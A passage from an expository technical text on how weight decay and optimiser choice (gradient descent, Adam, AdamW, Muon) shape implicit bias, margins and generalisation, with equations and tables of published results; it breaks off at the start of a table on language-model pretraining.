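Two controls support the step-size explanation. In the first, Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied decay either only to the normalised layers or only to the output layer, which has no normalisation. Decay on the normalised layers produced most of the benefit, and decay on the output layer made almost no difference. In the second, they trained without decay but rescaled each normalised layer after every epoch to the length it had in a run with decay. This rescaling changes the effective size of later steps without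 altering any prediction. It closed almost the whole gap in test accuracy between training with and without decay, and adding decay to the output layer closed the rest.

An effect that works through the step size should depend on the step-size schedule. The schedule may explain why weight decay did so little for the normalised Inception network on CIFAR-10. That run reduced the step size by 5% per epoch, whereas Zhang, Wang and colleagues divided it by ten three times. Nobody has isolated the schedule as the cause, and the architectures also differed.

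Newer experiments fit the same account. *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025) studies merging, which combines the weights of trained networks. In networks with normalisation layers, stronger decay improved both the individual networks and the gain from merging them. In a fully connected network without normalisation, the strength of decay had little effect on merging. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) attributes sudden jumps in the training loss to the combination of normalisation and decay. In its experiments, decay shrank the normalised layers much more than the output layer. As a normalised layer shrinks, its effective step size grows, which can eventually make training unstable.

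### Equal norms, different test errors

A larger effective step doesn't by itself explain why a network predicts better. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, Andriushchenko, D'Angelo and colleagues (2023) looked for the rest of the explanation. They trained networks, including VGGs without batch normalisation, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in two phases, first with a large or small constant step and then with a tiny one. The lowest test errors required both weight decay and a large step in the first phase. Minimising the penalised risk with small steps throughout gave worse classifiers, so the objective alone doesn't explain the benefit of weight decay.

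They then trained ResNets with the same weight decay and three different initial step sizes. After they cut the step size, the weight norms converged to the same value, but the test errors still differed. In a third experiment, they trained fully normalised ResNets without a penalty and kept the norm fixed by projecting the weights back to length 1 after every step. The initial step size still affected the final test error, and an intermediate value was best.

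Their explanation relies on the noise from random batches. They conjecture that the average prediction of a long run with large steps is close to that of the weights minimising

$$L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 + \eta\sigma^2\,\operatorname{Tr}\nabla^2L(w).$$

The last term penalises the total curvature of the loss, and $\sigma^2$ measures the gradient noise, which is roughly proportional to the training loss. Without weight decay, the weights can grow until the loss and the noise almost disappear. Weight decay keeps the norm bounded and the noise large, so on this account it strengthens the implicit penalty on curvature.

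Andriushchenko and colleagues checked this by copying the weights at regular points during the large-step phase and briefly training each copy with a small step. Copies taken later in the phase had lower curvature and test error. This agrees with the conjecture, which they leave unproved, but doesn't prove that lower curvature caused the better predictions. They call weight decay "never useful as an explicit regularizer" in their abstract but say "seldom" in their conclusion, and the experiments support the weaker wording.

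They also studied language models, which are trained on most of their text only about once. These models have little opportunity to memorise, so their training loss roughly estimates their loss on new text. They trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights for 50,000 steps. A given training loss corresponded to nearly the same validation loss at every strength of weight decay, so decay was not reducing overfitting. Decay did reduce the training loss when the step size fell during training, but not when the step size stayed constant.

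For a linear model trained with a constant step, a standard bound on the excess loss explains the difference:

$$(1-\eta\mu)^t\|w_0-w^*\|^2 + \eta\sigma^2,$$

where $\mu$ is a lower bound on the curvature. Larger steps remove the influence of the starting weights faster, but they leave more noise. Late in a run with a falling step size, the noise is already small, and the larger effective step that decay provides speeds up the remaining progress. In support of this, a run without decay but with a slightly larger step towards the end followed a similar course to the run with decay.

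Weight decay also prevented training from diverging in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with so few digits that adding 1 to 256 gives 256. With a step size of 0.001 and long text passages, every run without decay diverged in this format, while 32-bit training remained stable. Adding decay gave a lower final loss than reducing the step size did.

### Giving some examples more weight

The choice between a penalty and long training has a larger effect when some examples carry more weight than others. Importance weighting multiplies the loss of example $i$ by a number $c_i$, usually to make up for a group that is rarer in the training set than among the inputs the classifier will meet. With an exponential tail,

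$$c\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z-\ln c)}.$$

A weight of 256 has the same effect as lowering the example's score by 5.5, which matters a great deal when scores are around 5 but very little when they are around 500.

Take a positive example at $x = 1$, a negative one at $x = -1$ and a classifier $wx + b$, and give the negative example a weight of 256. Under the exponential loss, gradient flow from zero gives the signed scores $\ln(1+2t)$ and $\ln(1+512t)$. A penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w^2+b^2)$ gives scores that solve $ze^z = 2/\lambda$ and $ze^z = 512/\lambda$. The decision boundary is then at:

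| $t = 1/\lambda$ | Gradient flow | Penalised solution |
|---|---|---|
| $1$ | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| $100$ | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| $10^4$ | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| $10^6$ | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| $\infty$ | 0 | 0 |

At first the weight pushes the boundary far towards the positive example. Under both procedures, the boundary then returns slowly to the maximum-margin position, which here is the midpoint, as it did on the 1,000-to-1 data. A fixed penalty or stopping time preserves some of the weight's effect, but the amount depends on $\lambda$ or $t$ as well as on the weight.

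*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this loss of influence. According to a summary of that work in *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), the weights can still speed up convergence on imbalanced data. On the 1,000-to-1 data, for instance, giving the lone example a weight of 1,000 puts gradient flow on the maximum-margin direction from the start.

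The effect of class weights also fades in real networks. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network on 5,000 cat images and 5,000 dog images, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs there was no clear relationship. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test labels on average, while runs that differed only in their random initialisation agreed on 78%. The comparison is rough because each prediction in the first group was a majority vote over nine runs.

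The effect of the importance weights faded slowly. With the more extreme weights, a BERT language model trained to recognise paraphrases needed more than 100 epochs before its predictions settled, although people usually fine-tune it for three or four. Importance weights can therefore still matter at ordinary training lengths.

An $\ell_2$ penalty preserved part of the effect of the example weights, but dropout did not. Byrd and Lipton attribute the difference to the norm, which the penalty limits and dropout doesn't. They object that the strength of a penalty is an odd way to control how much an example's weight counts. Removing examples from one class changed the final predictions, and reweighting the remaining ones did not undo this. The maximum-margin limit accounts for both results, because removing an example can remove a support vector, while reweighting can't.

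The result for a ResNet with batch normalisation fits less easily, because the class weights still had an effect after 1,000 epochs. The effect vanished without the normalisation. Byrd and Lipton leave the mechanism open. The effective step size in a normalised layer shrinks as the norm of its weights grows, so these layers may have stopped changing much before the effect could fade, but the experiment doesn't test this.

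*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains why re-weighting the loss helps early in training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network on four MNIST digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network could distinguish the two common digits by step 40, but the two rare ones only around step 183. With loss weights inversely proportional to class size, it had learned all the distinctions more evenly by about step 70.

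In their simplified model, the network's last-layer features are free parameters, the loss is squared, and training starts from tiny weights. The time to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to the corresponding singular value of the label matrix. If the common classes are $R$ times larger, their singular value is $\sqrt R$ times larger, so the network learns to tell them apart $\sqrt R$ times sooner. Weighting each example's loss in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\text{class size}}$ makes the two times equal. Training with or without this weighting ends at the same fit to the labels, so the weighting helps only if training stops early. The model describes how the network learns the training data and doesn't predict test accuracy.

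### Accuracy on the worst group

A classifier can be accurate on average and still fail on a rare group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. They also used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the smallest group was blond men.

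They compared ordinary training on the average loss with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest one. In practice, group DRO is a form of importance weighting in which a group's weight rises while its loss is high. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group:

| Training | Waterbirds, average loss | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, average loss | CelebA, group DRO |
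|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard penalty, trained to convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong $\ell_2$ penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With the standard penalty of $\lambda = 0.0001$, every network fitted almost all its training images. A model with zero loss on every example minimises both the average and the worst-group loss, so the choice of objective hardly matters. More precisely, if $m$ is the smallest signed score, the worst group's average loss lies between $\ell(m)/n$ and $\ell(m)$. These bounds are enough to compare two directions in the maximum-margin argument, so group DRO leads to the same maximum margin as ordinary training when the loss has an exponential tail and the penalty vanishes. On CelebA the two methods did equally badly. On Waterbirds group DRO was still 17 points better, so those networks had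 not reached a common solution.

The strong penalty was 1,000 to 10,000 times the standard one and prevented the network from fitting the training data perfectly. With training on the average loss, the errors fell on the small groups, and their test accuracy dropped. Group DRO kept training accuracy high in these groups, and the gap between their training and test accuracy was small, so the stronger penalty improved the worst group's accuracy on new images.

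These ResNets use batch normalisation, so the strong penalty could not limit them just by shrinking the normalised layers. It may have acted through the output layer or the effective step size, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. On a language task with BERT, a stronger penalty did not help, but early stopping raised the worst-group accuracy of group DRO from 66.4% to 77.7%.

When combined with regularisation, fixed group weights give much of the benefit of group DRO on the image tasks. With the penalty and stopping time tuned for each method, weighting groups by their inverse frequency gave worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On the language task, fixed weights did worse than no weights. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, some choice of fixed weights always reproduces the group DRO solution,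 and they give a non-convex example where no choice does.

### Changing the tail of the loss

If the exponential tail makes training forget the weights, a heavier tail should preserve them. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, use a loss that falls like $1/z^\alpha$. For separable data and a linear classifier, they prove that gradient descent with small steps converges to the direction that minimises

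$$\sum_i \frac{c_i}{(y_i\, w\cdot x_i)^\alpha} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|w\| = 1 \text{ and all signed scores positive}.$$

The weights $c_i$ remain in the limit. In the two-example problem with the loss $1/z$, the ratio of the scores approaches $\sqrt[3]{256} \approx 6.3$, and the boundary converges to 0.73 instead of returning to the midpoint.

Wang and colleagues study two classes in very high dimension, with $\tau$ times as many training examples in one class as in the other and equal numbers at test time. The noise in different examples is nearly perpendicular, so each example's contribution to the weight vector grows like the cube root of its weight in the loss. For the classes to contribute equally, each rare example must contribute $\tau$ times as much as a common one, which requires $\tau^3$ times the weight, rather than the usual class-frequency correction of $\tau$. With a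 10:1 imbalance, the theory gives a weight of 1,000.

With weights of this order, the test error is at most $\exp(-cn\|\mu\|^4/(\tau d))$, where $\|\mu\|$ is the length of each class mean. The maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least $1/8$ when the imbalance is large enough. In some regimes, both bounds hold and the first tends to zero.

Wang and colleagues then trained networks on cats and dogs with a 10:1 imbalance and on a small part of CelebA, using balanced test sets. They compared cross-entropy with a loss whose tail is $1/z$:

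| When training stopped | Weights | Cats and dogs, cross-entropy | Cats and dogs, $1/z$ | CelebA, cross-entropy | CelebA, $1/z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a perfect fit | None | 60.5% | 56.4% | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| After a perfect fit | Usual | 57.8% | 60.4% | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| After a perfect fit | Raised to a power | 57.4% | 63.0% | 78.7% | 82.7% |
| Early | Usual | 62.5% | 63.4% | 84.9% | 84.0% |
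| Early | Raised to a power | 61.2% | 63.5% | 85.1% | 85.9% |

Once the classifiers fit the training data perfectly, the weights helped only with the heavier-tailed loss, as the theory predicts. Without weights, that loss did worse than cross-entropy, which is consistent with the earlier result that common examples keep their influence under such a loss.

On CelebA, however, early-stopped cross-entropy with the usual weights beat every network in the table that was trained past a perfect fit. Combining early stopping with a heavier tail brought little or no further gain. The heavier tail is most useful to someone who wants to train until the data are fitted.

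Discarding data can also work better for the worst group. On CelebA, training with cross-entropy on a subset with equal group sizes gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.1%, compared with 53.3% for the tuned heavy-tailed loss. The difference is large even though the first figure has a standard error of 8.6 points.

One can also keep the exponential tail and adjust the scores. Multiplying a class's scores by a constant changes the limit, but adding a constant doesn't, because that is equivalent to weighting the class's examples. If the loss for the negative example is $e^{-z/2}$ instead of $e^{-z}$, the maximum-margin problem requires that example to score at least 2, and the boundary in the two-example problem stays at $1/3$. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* extends the theory of gradient descent to such adjusted losses. A version that both multiplies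 and adds constants reached 69.3% on cats and dogs, against 67.3% for the tuned heavy-tailed loss. Reaching 69.3% took a wider search than the method's inventors had recommended, and within their range it reached only 58.6%.

*Thumb on the Scale* studies example weighting when one retrains only the last layer of a network and has more examples than parameters to fit. If the data are not separable in this setting, the weighted risk can have a finite minimiser that depends on the example weights, so they still affect the classifier however long training continues.

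## Adam, AdamW and Muon: other optimisers, other norms, and weight decay in language models

Gradient descent tends towards solutions with a small Euclidean norm because it measures the length of a step in that norm. People train most language models with Adam, AdamW or Muon, which measure steps differently. Without a penalty, these optimisers can lead to solutions that are small in some other norm, and weight decay is no longer equivalent to a squared-norm penalty.

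### Steepest descent in a chosen norm

To first order, a small step $u$ changes the loss by $\nabla L \cdot u$. Steepest descent in a given norm picks the step that lowers the loss most among all steps of the same norm. In the $\ell_2$ norm, this is a step along the negative gradient. In the $\ell_1$ norm, it is coordinate descent, the method behind AdaBoost. The $\ell_\infty$ norm lets every weight move by the full amount, so they all move equally far, each in the direction that lowers the loss. This is called sign descent. For the single example $x = (2,1)$, sign descent always moves along $(1,1)$, the direction of the smallest weights in the $\ell_\infty$ norm that give the example a score of 1.

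Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) prove the general rule in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*. On separable data with the exponential loss, steepest descent in any norm reaches the largest possible margin in that norm, from any start, if the steps are small enough. For infinitesimal steps the proof is short. Let $S = \sum_i e^{-z_i}$ be the loss, let $\gamma$ be the best margin, and let $v$ be a vector of norm 1 that attains it. Moving along $v$ would lower the loss, per unit of distance, by

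$$-v\cdot\nabla S = \sum_i e^{-z_i}\,(y_i\, v\cdot x_i) \;\geq\; \gamma S.$$

Steepest descent lowers it at least as fast. After travelling a distance $r$ it has therefore raised $\ln(1/S)$ by at least $\gamma r$, while the norm of the weights has grown by at most $r$. The smallest score is at least $\ln(1/S)$, so

$$\frac{\min_i z_i}{\|w\|} \;\geq\; \frac{\gamma r - \ln S(0)}{r + \|w_0\|},$$

which tends to $\gamma$ as $r$ grows. Rosset and colleagues had shown that a vanishing $\ell_p$ penalty leads to the same margin. The two procedures therefore still agree in other norms, as long as the penalty uses the optimiser's own norm.

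No such rule holds for the squared loss. Gunasekar and colleagues ran steepest descent in the $\ell_{4/3}$ norm on two examples in three dimensions. The final weights depended on the step size, and even with infinitesimal steps they were not the smallest-norm fit. Under the squared loss, the weights move only a finite distance during training, so the early steps still affect where they end up.

The rule also holds for deep networks, in the same weaker form as for gradient descent. Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) prove in *Flavors of Margin* that once a homogeneous network fits its training data, its smoothed margin in the optimiser's norm never decreases, and that every limiting direction is a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem in that norm. Lyu and Li's proof splits the velocity into outward and sideways parts, which works only for the Euclidean norm. The general proof instead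 uses the fact that steepest descent lowers the loss at least as fast, per unit of distance, as scaling up the weights would.

Most weights in a network form matrices, which have their own norms. The Frobenius norm is the Euclidean length of all the entries. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, the most the matrix can stretch a vector. If the gradient has the singular value decomposition $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, steepest descent in the spectral norm moves along $-UV^\top$, the negative gradient with every non-zero singular value set to 1. Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, prove that for linear classifiers trained with cross-entropy, spectral descent approaches the maximum margin in the spectral norm, and sign descent approaches it in the max-norm, the largest absolute entry. With suitable step sizes,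 the shortfall in either margin shrinks like $1/\sqrt t$, where $t$ is the number of steps.

One example with a positive label shows how the solutions differ. Suppose the input is a matrix $A$ with rows $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$, and the score is the sum of the products of corresponding entries of $A$ and $W$.

| Method | Norm | Direction of $W$ | Best margin in that norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Frobenius | Rows $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ | 3.16 |
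| Sign descent | Largest entry | Rows $(1,1)$ and $(1,1)$ | 6 |
| Spectral descent | Spectral | Rows $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | 4 |

### Which norm Adam prefers

Adam keeps running averages of the gradient $g_t$ and of its square, and divides one by the root of the other, separately for each weight:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t^2,$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\varepsilon}.$$

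The usual version also corrects both averages for starting at zero. The stability constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero and is $10^{-8}$ by default in PyTorch. While the gradient is much larger than $\varepsilon$ and changes slowly, $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$ is close to $\pm1$ and Adam behaves like sign descent. Once the gradient is much smaller than $\varepsilon$, the denominator is nearly constant and Adam behaves like gradient descent with step size $\eta_t/\varepsilon$.

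The bias proved for Adam depends on whether $\varepsilon$ is positive or zero. Wang and co-authors showed in 2021 and 2022 that with a fixed positive $\varepsilon$ Adam eventually favours the $\ell_2$ margin, because the gradient on separable data falls below $\varepsilon$. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) object in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that people seldom train for that long. They set $\varepsilon$ to zero and prove that Adam reaches the maximum $\ell_\infty$ margin on linear classifiers, provided $\beta_1 \leq \beta_2$ and the step sizes fall to zero while their sum diverges. With steps proportional to $t^{-2/3}$, the shortfall in the margin shrinks like $t^{-1/3}$ up to a logarithmic factor, much faster than the $1/\log t$ rate of gradient descent.

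For a small positive $\varepsilon$, the two results describe successive stages of one run. For example, with $x = (2,1)$, the exponential loss and $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, Adam moves along $(1,1)$ until the gradient is about as small as $\varepsilon$, at a score of about 18 and weights near $(6.1, 6.1)$. It then moves along $(2,1)$. The ratio of the weights reaches 1.5, halfway between the ratios for the two solutions, when the weights are about $(18.4, 12.3)$. The loss is then $5\times10^{-22}$, and reaching this point takes about $4\times10^{15}$ steps at a constant step size of 0.001.

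Fan and Szepesvári (2026) prove in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* that this delay is general. By the time the updates become gradient-like, the weights have a length of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and they must move a comparable distance to change direction. Under gradient descent, the distance travelled grows only logarithmically with the sum of the step sizes. For steps proportional to $t^{-a}$ with $\tfrac13 < a < 1$, the updates become gradient-like after about $(\log(1/\varepsilon))^{1/(1-a)}$ steps, but the number of steps needed to bring the Euclidean margin within a fixed small distance of its maximum grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$. In their experiments with 64 points in 128 dimensions and $\varepsilon = 10^{-11}$, the updates were within about 6% of the scaled gradient while 83% of the gap in Euclidean margin remained.

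All these theorems use the whole training set at every step. With one example per step, $v_t$ averages the squares of individual gradients, not the square of their average, so the ratio need not be close to a sign. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which this version of Adam converges to the maximum $\ell_2$ margin even without a stability constant. In general, the norm it implicitly minimises depends on the data. By contrast, Signum, which takes the sign of the averaged gradient, remains biased towards the maximum $\ell_\infty$ margin at every batch size.

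### Adam's preference can depend on the run

AdaGrad, a predecessor of Adam, divides the gradient by the square root of the sum of all its past squares. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that on separable data this sum stays finite. The early gradients' share of it therefore never vanishes, and the limiting direction can depend on the starting weights and the step size. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, November 2026) shows that this is often true of Adam too, even though its running average discounts old gradients exponentially fast.

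They study homogeneous networks of degree $D$ with $\varepsilon = 0$, full batches and step sizes proportional to $t^\alpha$, in continuous time. They assume that the loss tends to zero and that the normalised margin stays above some positive number. The behaviour then depends on $\alpha$ and $D$:

| Degree | Slow regime, $\alpha < \frac1D - 1$ | Intermediate regime | Fast regime, $\alpha > \frac1D - \frac12$ |
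|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0 | 0 to 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| 2 | Below −0.5 | −0.5 to 0 | Above 0 |
| 3 | Below −0.67 | −0.67 to −0.17 | Above −0.17 |
| 10 | Below −0.9 | −0.9 to −0.4 | Above −0.4 |

A constant step size ($\alpha = 0$) is in the fast regime for every network of degree above 2, but a step size that falls like $1/\sqrt t$ is not in that regime for any network.

The thresholds come from a limit on how fast $\sqrt{v_t}$ can shrink in Adam. Since $v_t \ge \beta_2 v_{t-1}$, it can shrink no faster than $e^{-ct/2}$, where $c = -\ln\beta_2$. If Adam took sign-like steps throughout, the weights would grow like $t^{\alpha+1}$ and the scores like $t^{D(\alpha+1)}$. In the slow regime the exponent $D(\alpha+1)$ is below 1, so the gradient shrinks slowly enough for $\sqrt{v_t}$ to shrink with it. The steps then stay sign-like and the network tends to a KKT point of the $\ell_\infty$ margin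 problem, as Gronich and Vardi had already proved for smooth networks.

When the power is above 1, sign-like steps would shrink the gradient faster than $\sqrt{v_t}$ can fall. The ratio $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$ therefore drops, which slows training until the loss falls at the same rate as $\sqrt{v_t}$:

$$\ln(1/L) \approx \frac{c}{2}\,t.$$

To leading order, this rate depends only on $\beta_2$. For $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the loss falls tenfold about every 4,600 steps under any schedule in these two regimes.

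The same balance determines how long early gradients affect Adam's steps. The scores now grow like $t$, so the weights grow like $t^{1/D}$ and move at a speed of order $t^{1/D-1}$. This speed is the step size $t^\alpha$ times the ratio $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, so the ratio must shrink like $t^{-\zeta}$, where $\zeta = \alpha - (\frac1D - 1)$. Multiplying $v_t$ by $e^{ct}$ cancels its exponential decay, so new squared gradients can only increase the product. The product's relative growth rate is proportional to $g_t^2/v_t$, and thus to $t^{-2\zeta}$. For $\zeta \leq \frac12$, this rate summed over time is infinite, and the contribution of the early gradients becomes negligible. For $\zeta > \frac12$, the fast regime, the sum is finite, and $e^{ct}v_t$ converges for each weight $j$ to a value $\omega_j$ that still depends on the early gradients.

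From then on, Adam is gradient descent with momentum and a fixed relative step size of $1/\sqrt{\omega_j}$ for weight $j$. Gronich and Vardi prove that any limiting direction is a KKT point of

$$\min_w \tfrac12\sum_j \sqrt{\omega_j}\,w_j^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad z_i(w)\geq1 \text{ for all } i.$$

This is a maximum-margin problem in a weighted $\ell_2$ norm, but the norm depends on the training run, so a different initialisation can lead to a different norm and therefore a different classifier.

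Their counterexample is a linear network with one hidden unit per layer, $f(x) = b_1\cdots b_{D-1}\,(u\cdot x)$. It has two positive examples in the directions $(B,1)$ and $(M,0)$, with $M$ much larger than $B$. The second example produces large early gradients for $u_1$, but its score soon becomes so high that only the first example matters. In the limit,

$$\frac{u_1}{u_2} = B\sqrt{\frac{\omega_2}{\omega_1}}.$$

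Gradient descent would give the ratio $B$, and sign descent would give 1. Adam can reach any ratio between 0 and 1, depending on the starting weights.

So no function $R$ of the weights can replace the norm for every run. With a suitable starting point, training can end at any point of a surface on which the first example scores exactly 1. If each of these points is a KKT point for minimising $R$, the gradient of $R$ is perpendicular to the surface everywhere, so $R$ is constant along it. Other datasets give other surfaces, and together these force $R$ to be constant on the whole space. For wider linear networks, Gronich and Vardi prove the same for every convex $R$, which rules out all squared norms but does not rule out a non-convex function. In the intermediate regime they recover the $\ell_\infty$ margin, assuming that the gradient's direction converges to a vector without zero entries.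 Whether this assumption is necessary is open.

They tested the theory on three-layer ReLU networks that classified 1,024 handwritten digits as even or odd. With schedules from $t^{-0.5}$ to constant steps, the loss fell at the predicted rate late in training. With $t^{-0.7}$, which is in the slow regime, it fell considerably more slowly. The $\ell_\infty$ margin was largest with the slow schedule and smallest with the fast ones. These runs started from very small weights and continued until the loss reached $10^{-20}$. With ordinary starting weights and $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, the schedules ranked the same by $\ell_\infty$ margin until training ended, at a loss of $10^{-10}$ or after a million steps, although $\varepsilon$ had begun to matter by then.

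### When Muon loses its spectral preference

Muon applies spectral descent to a running average of the gradients. Computing $UV^\top$ exactly at every step is expensive for large matrices, so Muon approximates it. It divides the averaged gradient by its Frobenius norm plus a small $\varepsilon$, then applies a polynomial five times that maps each singular value $s$ to

$$3.4445\,s - 4.7750\,s^3 + 2.0315\,s^5.$$

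In *From Spectral to Frobenius* (October 2026), Wu, Mansouri and Zhu prove that these shortcuts change the limit. For very small $s$ only the first term matters, and five applications multiply $s$ by $3.4445^5 \approx 485$. When the gradient is tiny compared with $\varepsilon$, Muon's update is therefore about $485/\varepsilon$ times the gradient, as in ordinary gradient descent. The errors in this approximation are of the order of the squared gradient, and they add up to a finite total over the whole run. Muon's weights therefore stay within a bounded distance of those from a gradient-descent run while both grow without bound, so both tend to the maximum Frobenius margin.

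Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero does not restore the spectral solution. In the matrix example above, the normalised gradient has singular values 0.95 and 0.32. After five applications of the polynomial they are 0.75 and 1.13, so the smaller one is now the larger. Training from zero then ends in a direction that has a spectral margin of 2.99 instead of 4 and doesn't maximise the Frobenius margin either. The polynomial's coefficients make small singular values grow quickly, but the values never settle at 1, as they would under the slower cubic polynomial $\frac32 s - \frac12 s^3$.

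| Applications per step | $\varepsilon$ | Polynomial | Limiting margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Positive | Either | Frobenius |
| Fixed number | Zero | Either | Can be neither |
| Number tends to infinity | Zero or positive | Cubic | Spectral |
| Number tends to infinity | Zero | Muon's own | Weights may not converge |
| Number grows like $\log t$ | Positive | Cubic | Spectral |
| Number grows like $\log t$ | Shrinks with the gradient | Muon's own | Spectral |

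This result needs the same caution as the one about Adam's $\ell_2$ limit. With Muon's default $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$, the update becomes proportional to the gradient only when the gradient is well below $2\times10^{-10}$. With the default settings and inputs of norm 1, the theorem also requires a step size below $10^{-9}$ for the logistic loss. The exponential loss allows about $2\times10^{-4}$ when the margin is 0.1. The theorem does not cover larger steps.

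### Decoupled weight decay is a constraint

One can add weight decay to Adam in two ways. The first is to put a penalty $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$ into the objective, so that its gradient $\lambda w$ enters both running averages. Adam then divides the pull towards zero by $\sqrt{v_t}$ along with everything else, and weights with large gradients shrink less. The second is decoupled decay, which Loshchilov and Hutter introduced as AdamW. It leaves the averages alone and shrinks the weights directly:

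$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,w_t - \eta_t\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}.$$

A single weight $w$ with loss $\frac12(w-5)^2$ shows the difference. The penalised objective has its minimum at $5/(1+\lambda)$, which is 4.55 for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 3.33 for $\lambda = 0.5$. For decoupled decay, we can treat $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$ as the sign of the gradient. Below 5, the loss then pushes the weight up by $\eta_t$ at each step and decay pulls it down by $\eta_t\lambda w$, so the weight rises until it reaches the smaller of 5 and $1/\lambda$. It ends at 5 for $\lambda = 0.1$, with no shrinkage, and at 2 for $\lambda = 0.5$. Multiplying the loss by 100 would change the penalised solution but not AdamW's.

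Xie and Li (2024) prove the general statement in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*. If full-batch AdamW converges, its limit is a KKT point of

$$\min_w L(w) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|w\|_\infty \leq \frac1\lambda,$$

and for a convex loss it is the constrained minimum. They assume that $\beta_1 \leq \beta_2$ and that the step sizes never increase and have an infinite sum, and they ignore $\varepsilon$. For $\beta_1 > \beta_2$, they give an example in which AdamW converges to a different point.

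Sign descent with decay shows where the constraint comes from. Its step is

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,w_t + \eta_t\lambda\left(-\frac{\operatorname{sign}(g_t)}{\lambda}\right),$$

a weighted average of the current weights and a corner of the cube $\|w\|_\infty \leq 1/\lambda$. The corner is the point of the cube where the linearised loss is lowest. Optimisers have known this procedure since 1956 as the Frank–Wolfe method for constrained problems. Weights that start inside the cube never leave it, and weights that start outside approach it exponentially fast. The argument works for steepest descent in any norm, with a ball of radius $1/\lambda$ in that norm.

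Decoupled decay therefore bounds the spectral norm of each weight matrix by $1/\lambda$ under Muon, as *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) proves. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) credits Sfyraki and Wang with linking Muon with decoupled decay to the Frank–Wolfe method. Decoupled decay gives a similar bound for any optimiser whose updates have limited size, but such an optimiser need not find the lowest loss within the bound.

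For separable classification, the form of decay decides whether the explicit and the implicit preference point the same way. On the example $x = (2,1)$ with the logistic loss:

| Procedure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, with or without a squared $\ell_2$ penalty | Along $(2,1)$ |
| Adam with $\varepsilon = 0$ and no decay | Along $(1,1)$ |
| Adam with a squared $\ell_2$ penalty, if it converges | Along $(2,1)$ |
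| AdamW | The point $(1/\lambda,\ 1/\lambda)$ |

A squared penalty moves Adam away from the solution it would find without one, however small $\lambda$ is. Decoupled decay keeps the direction of Adam's solution and limits its $\ell_\infty$ norm. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the constrained solutions follow the $\ell_\infty$ regularisation path to the maximum $\ell_\infty$ margin.

### Weight decay in language models

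A language model is a classifier whose classes are the tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. Most of the theorems above have little bearing on how people train one. The same words can have several continuations, so even a perfect model of the language has a positive loss, and training gets nowhere near a loss of $10^{-10}$. At a loss of 3.43, for instance, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 3% (as a geometric mean). The result about AdamW doesn't require separable data, but its bound is loose. The usual $\lambda = 0.1$ allows each weight a size of up to 10, but a weight reaches that size only if its updates keep going in the same direction. With noisy batches, $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$ is usually well below 1 in size, so decay balances it at much smaller weights.

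Andriushchenko and colleagues found that weight decay mainly helps the optimisation when each text appears only once. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) instead studied repeated text, giving models only 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited training time. With the usual decay of 0.1, the validation loss eventually rose with more passes over the data. It also rose with model size. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even though the team had tuned the step size and the number of passes for each.

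They then tuned the decay as well, and found these best settings for AdamW:

| Parameters | 150 million | 300 million | 600 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
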